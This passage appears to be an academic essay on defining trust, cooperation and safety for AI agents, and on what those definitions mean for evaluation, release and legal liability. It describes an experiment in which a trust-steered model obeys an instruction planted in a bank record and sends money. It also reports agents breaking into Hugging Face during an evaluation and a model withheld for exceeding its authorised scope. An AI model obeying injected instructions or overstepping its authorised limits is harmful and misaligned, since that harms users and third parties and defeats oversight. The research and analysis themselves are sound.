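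*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive experiment on trust. It follows Mayer and colleagues (1995) in defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations in which a user makes a claim that an assistant can't check, such as having a qualification or having completed a step. Each conversation has two possible replies that both do what the user asked, but only one relies on the claim. This separates distrust from refusal, since an assistant can doubt the claim and still help.

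The researchers used 1,800 of the conversations to learn a set of directions, one for each layer, that made the trusting reply more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. They tested the directions on the other 200 conversations, using six models from three families. A separate language model compared steered with unsteered replies and judged which were more trusting. In all six models, stronger steering towards trust or distrust moved the replies further that way. The researchers also gave Qwen3.5-27B a bank record with a planted instruction to send money. The model ignored the instruction and finished its original task when steered towards distrust, but made the payment when steered towards trust.

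Lasnier and colleagues learned separate directions for the user's message and for the assistant's reply. Both sets worked although they had little in common, and the researchers don't claim to have found a single location for trust in the model. They also warn that a successful intervention doesn't by itself distinguish trust from related concepts. For example, a model that relies more on users' claims might be more trusting, or only more inclined to agree.

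If trusting is an attitude of the trustor, it should be possible to change it by changing only the trustor, and the researchers appear to have done this. The users in the 2,000 conversations were also fictional, so no real person's honesty or competence could have affected the result. The experiment fits the internal view, whose defenders will say that the models trusted people who didn't exist. It also fits Taddeo's view that trust is a property of a relation, because Taddeo could accept every measurement and say that the models only behaved as they would have if they had been trusting someone.

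## How the choice of definition affects evaluation, release and responsibility

People can agree about everything an agent does and still define "cooperative" differently, perhaps because they use the word for different purposes. Researchers also define "alignment" differently. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation between two things and find that researchers disagree about both. Some want an AI's measurable behaviour to match its developer's intentions. Others want deployed systems to meet a social standard, whatever the developer intended. Those who fear that a future AI will seize power care most about the goal it optimises for.

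These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps its users but may also make a dangerous system more competent. Training a purchasing agent to share its forecasts more readily makes it better suited to supply contracts but worse suited to auctions.

### Four uses for one word

A developer can change an agent's weights, prompt or tools but can't choose the partners and contracts it will meet in the market, so the developer needs to know which internal dispositions to aim for. Defining cooperation and trust by internal properties is convenient here, although the developer still has to choose those dispositions with some partners in mind.

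Evaluators want to predict what an agent will do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for this, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If the agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs, it scores (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds 9 times out of 10 scores 0.64, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails scores 1. A supplier's agent that never delivered would therefore score 1 without being cooperative, though a manufacturer could plan around it more easily than around one that delivered at random. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

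An operator chooses an agent for a particular job, so some measurements matter more than others. For example, an agent that takes the same steps every time is easier to audit, but Rabanser and colleagues note that such consistency may be less desirable in open-ended creative work.

A court compares what happened with what someone had a duty to do. OpenAI's agent Operator once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The same clicks would have been acceptable if the user had confirmed the order, so a court couldn't find the fault by examining the clicks alone.

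Courts might also use measurements of how agents tend to behave. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a proposal under which an AI behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AIs doing the same kind of work. Suppose human buyers cause a loss by revealing confidential data in 60 of 6,000 purchases, and AI agents do so in 20 of 4,000. The combined rate is 80 ÷ 10,000 = 0.8%, so a purchasing agent with a rate of 0.7% passes. If other firms then install better agents and the number of losses caused by AIs falls from 20 to 4, the combined rate becomes 64 ÷ 10,000 = 0.64%. The first agent now fails, even though its software and its own rate have not changed.

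The dispute is partly about what the definition is for, but giving each profession its own definition wouldn't end it, because the professions read each other's documents. For example, an evaluator calls an agent "cooperative" in a report, an operator relies on that report when choosing an agent, and a lawyer produces the report in court after something goes wrong.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

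In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor started a similar dispute about safety with *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, we can't meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context.

One example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing.

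This is close to a duplicate test, since the same model in the same state could write the same email for a marketer and for a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the subject consented.

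Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, replied that May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He means that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, while other interventions belong in the larger system or the setting where people use it.

But the thing we change need not be the thing that has the property. Herd immunity is a property of a population, yet doctors produce it by vaccinating individuals. O'Keefe could therefore accept that safety depends on context and still want developers to change the model.

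Narayanan and Kapoor make claims about both definition and intervention. They say that safety questions need a context, and they recommend putting the main defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of harmful websites. They add that aligning models isn't useless. So they and O'Keefe disagree about intervention mainly over how much model-level work can achieve, and a better definition of "safety" wouldn't settle that.

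The argument from missing context seems weaker for agents than for models that only answer questions, because an agent can look things up. A purchasing agent could read the auction rules before sending a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that giving a model extensive access to a user's personal information might help it judge the user's intentions, but would violate the security principle of giving each component only the access it needs. Similarly, an agent that could open all of the manufacturer's contracts would know more about the manufacturer's obligations, but a rival who fooled the agent could also learn more from it.

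Since then, both sides have written mostly about policy. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they weren't against alignment, which had reduced harmful outputs, but that the main defences against misaligned AI should also be outside the model. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues for making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies release, partly because models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They would, for instance, fund the search for security flaws in hospitals and power grids. They still list the 2024 essay among their foundational work in *At a glance*, the newsletter's index. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that control is sufficient without alignment. If an agent could defeat the controls around it, its internal dispositions would matter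 much more, however "safety" is defined.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever controls them and will break the law for that person's benefit. An AI agent that receives an illegal order isn't deterred by fear of prison, as a human official might be. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want governments to prove that agents are law-following before using them for surveillance, prosecution or other coercive work. They don't argue for a similar requirement on private firms.

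The full proposal in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights, although current law imposes duties only on persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the legal and technical case, calls this new legal status the proposal's central innovation. The proposal combines an internal disposition with an external norm. Training would make the agent ready to refuse illegal orders, but the law determines which orders are illegal.

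### Intended purpose and authorised scope

The EU's AI Act also refers to both settings and models. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Two identical programs could therefore have different intended purposes if their documents differ. If a manufacturer started using its purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the new purpose could make the agent a high-risk system under the Act. The manufacturer would then take on a provider's duties, even if it hadn't changed the software.

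The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code for model developers, focuses more on the model itself. Its list of sources of systemic risk includes model propensities, among them lawlessness and "colluding" with other AI systems. Whether coordination counts as collusion depends on the market's rules, so a test for this propensity must either include those rules or measure a general readiness to coordinate, which may be harmless.

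Rules about models matter most when an agent does harm outside any intended use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent in an evaluation isn't yet serving a customer, so a rule that considered only the intended purpose might not cover it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the Act's separate rules for models should be read in light of their purpose, so that companies have to report such incidents.

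Release decisions also mix the two approaches. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That scope is a norm, since someone has to decide what it includes. But OpenAI withheld the model from all its customers, whose limits would have differed from those in the tests. This makes sense if the tests revealed a general tendency to exceed whatever limits are set, which would be an internal property.

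An agent that usually respects its limits may still be unfit for release. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

### Rewriting the mandate and certifying too much

A norm-based definition lets an operator make an agent "cooperative" by changing what it asks of the agent. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use shows how this could happen:

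safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

Severity is at most 1, and a violation is a breach of a constraint listed before the test. Suppose the purchasing agent sends its forecast to a rival in 50 of 200 auctions, and each breach has a severity of 1. Its score is 1 − (0.25 × 1) = 0.75. The manufacturer then deletes the ban on sharing from the agent's mandate. If the evaluator takes the constraints from the mandate, the score rises to 1, even if the agent shares as many forecasts as before and the sellers lose as much.

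An AI henchman would do well on such a test. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine tax agents that pick the government's political opponents for audits, which might be what the person in charge asked for. Taking some constraints from the law helps, because an operator can't change the law by editing a file. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan don't think an agent should have to follow every law, so someone still has to choose which laws it must follow.

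An internal definition lets a developer test an agent in a few settings and certify it for every setting. Safety engineers have long tried to prevent this. As McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, they often rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. A humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers need to limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot are probably the maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

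Some engineering standards allow a company to analyse a component without knowing where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues say this is difficult in practice, and give the example of a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one at each wheel, one on the rear axle plus one at each front wheel, or motors for the rear wheels only. Analysing every possible layout is more complex than analysing the one in an actual car.

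A general certificate of cooperativeness would need even more testing. With 5 kinds of partner, 6 sets of rules and 4 levels of stakes, there are 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations. Running each one 100 times takes 12,000 runs, and every new kind of partner adds another 2,400. A developer is likely to test some combinations and assume the agent behaves similarly in the rest.

Developers also have a legal reason to want broad certificates. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people believe safety is a property of models partly because that would be convenient. Companies would know whether a model was safe enough to release, and would be liable only if their guarantee failed. By the same logic, a developer whose agent was certified as cooperative could blame the operator for any later trouble.

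### A trait profile and a verdict

Dividing the definition into two parts reduces both risks. The first part is a trait profile, which records how the agent tends to behave over a stated range of partners, rules and wordings. The second is a verdict on a particular deployment, which names the partners and the norms. If *s* is again the agent's internal state and *e* its surroundings, the parts have the form

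profile = T(*s*)

verdict = V(*s*, *e*, B, N)

where B is the named partners and N the named norms. Once the evaluator has fixed the range of tests, all duplicates have the same profile, but they can receive different verdicts. The profile should cover the whole agent, so it needs what the workshop proceedings describe as an evaluation of a model inside a larger system, not of a model alone.

Suppose an evaluator tests the purchasing agent and gets these results:

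- When it hasn't read any rules about sharing, it sends an accurate forecast to the designated counterpart 98% of the time.
- When it could look up the rules first, it does so 12% of the time.
- When it has read a rule that forbids sharing, it withholds the forecast 95% of the time.

The manufacturer can use these figures to predict how often the agent would do what each setting requires, though none of them shows whether the agent is cooperative. Under the supply contract, which requires sharing, the agent would comply about 98% of the time, assuming that reading the contract wouldn't make it less likely to share. In the auction, which forbids sharing, the agent would comply if it read the ban and obeyed it, or if it didn't read the ban but happened to send nothing. The chance of this is about 13% (0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.02).

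| Deployment | Verdict if the agent shares its forecast | How often it would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | Cooperates with the other firm, as the contract requires | 98% |
| Auction, with the ban only in the firm's files | Cooperates with the rival against the seller, in breach of the rules | 13% |
| Auction, with the ban in the agent's prompt | Cooperates with the rival against the seller, in breach of the rules | 95% |

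The first two rows describe duplicates, but the third describes an agent with a different prompt. A developer or operator would have to test that agent again before relying on the 95% figure. Still, the profile suggests that pasting the auction rules into the prompt would be an easy remedy.

The two parts also help divide responsibility. If the developer disclosed that the agent rarely looks up rules, and the manufacturer sent it into an auction without telling it the rules, the manufacturer seems mostly at fault. If the developer's report said only that the agent was "cooperative", the manufacturer has a good complaint against the developer. The workshop proceedings also describe a proposal under which the law would demand less care of a developer the more reasonably its AI behaved. A court applying it would look more favourably on an agent that looked up the rules and found an outdated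 version than on one that never looked.

### Objections from each camp

The purchasing agent's profile completely defines the trait, much as a doctor can describe a patient's allergy without listing every restaurant where it might cause trouble. An evaluator who only wants to predict behaviour could stop there, and defenders of the internal view may say that the verdict only records how things turned out. But the profile doesn't include a threshold above which the agent counts as cooperative, so operators who read the word on a certificate will each supply one to suit their own work.

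Relational theorists may object that the verdict mixes a question about partners and payoffs with one about rules. The table partly addresses this objection by using separate clauses, "cooperates with the rival against the seller" and "in breach of the rules". A relational theorist could accept the first and treat the second as a legal note. But partners and payoffs alone can't show whether the agent did its part, as with the supplier that never received its weekly figures.

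Supporters of the norm-based view may object that the profile is less neutral than it looks. Someone chose to test whether the agent looks up rules rather than, for example, whether it warns suppliers of sudden changes, and that choice reflects a view of what agents owe their partners. An operator could also still name whichever norms make its agent look good. The two-part definition doesn't prevent this but makes it easier to detect. If every verdict must cite a dated version of the mandate, a seller can see that the manufacturer deleted the ban on sharing in March and that the agent's score rose in April. Unwritten norms, like the human buyers' old habit of phoning suppliers, are harder to handle because the evaluator and the operator may not think to name them until the agent breaks them.
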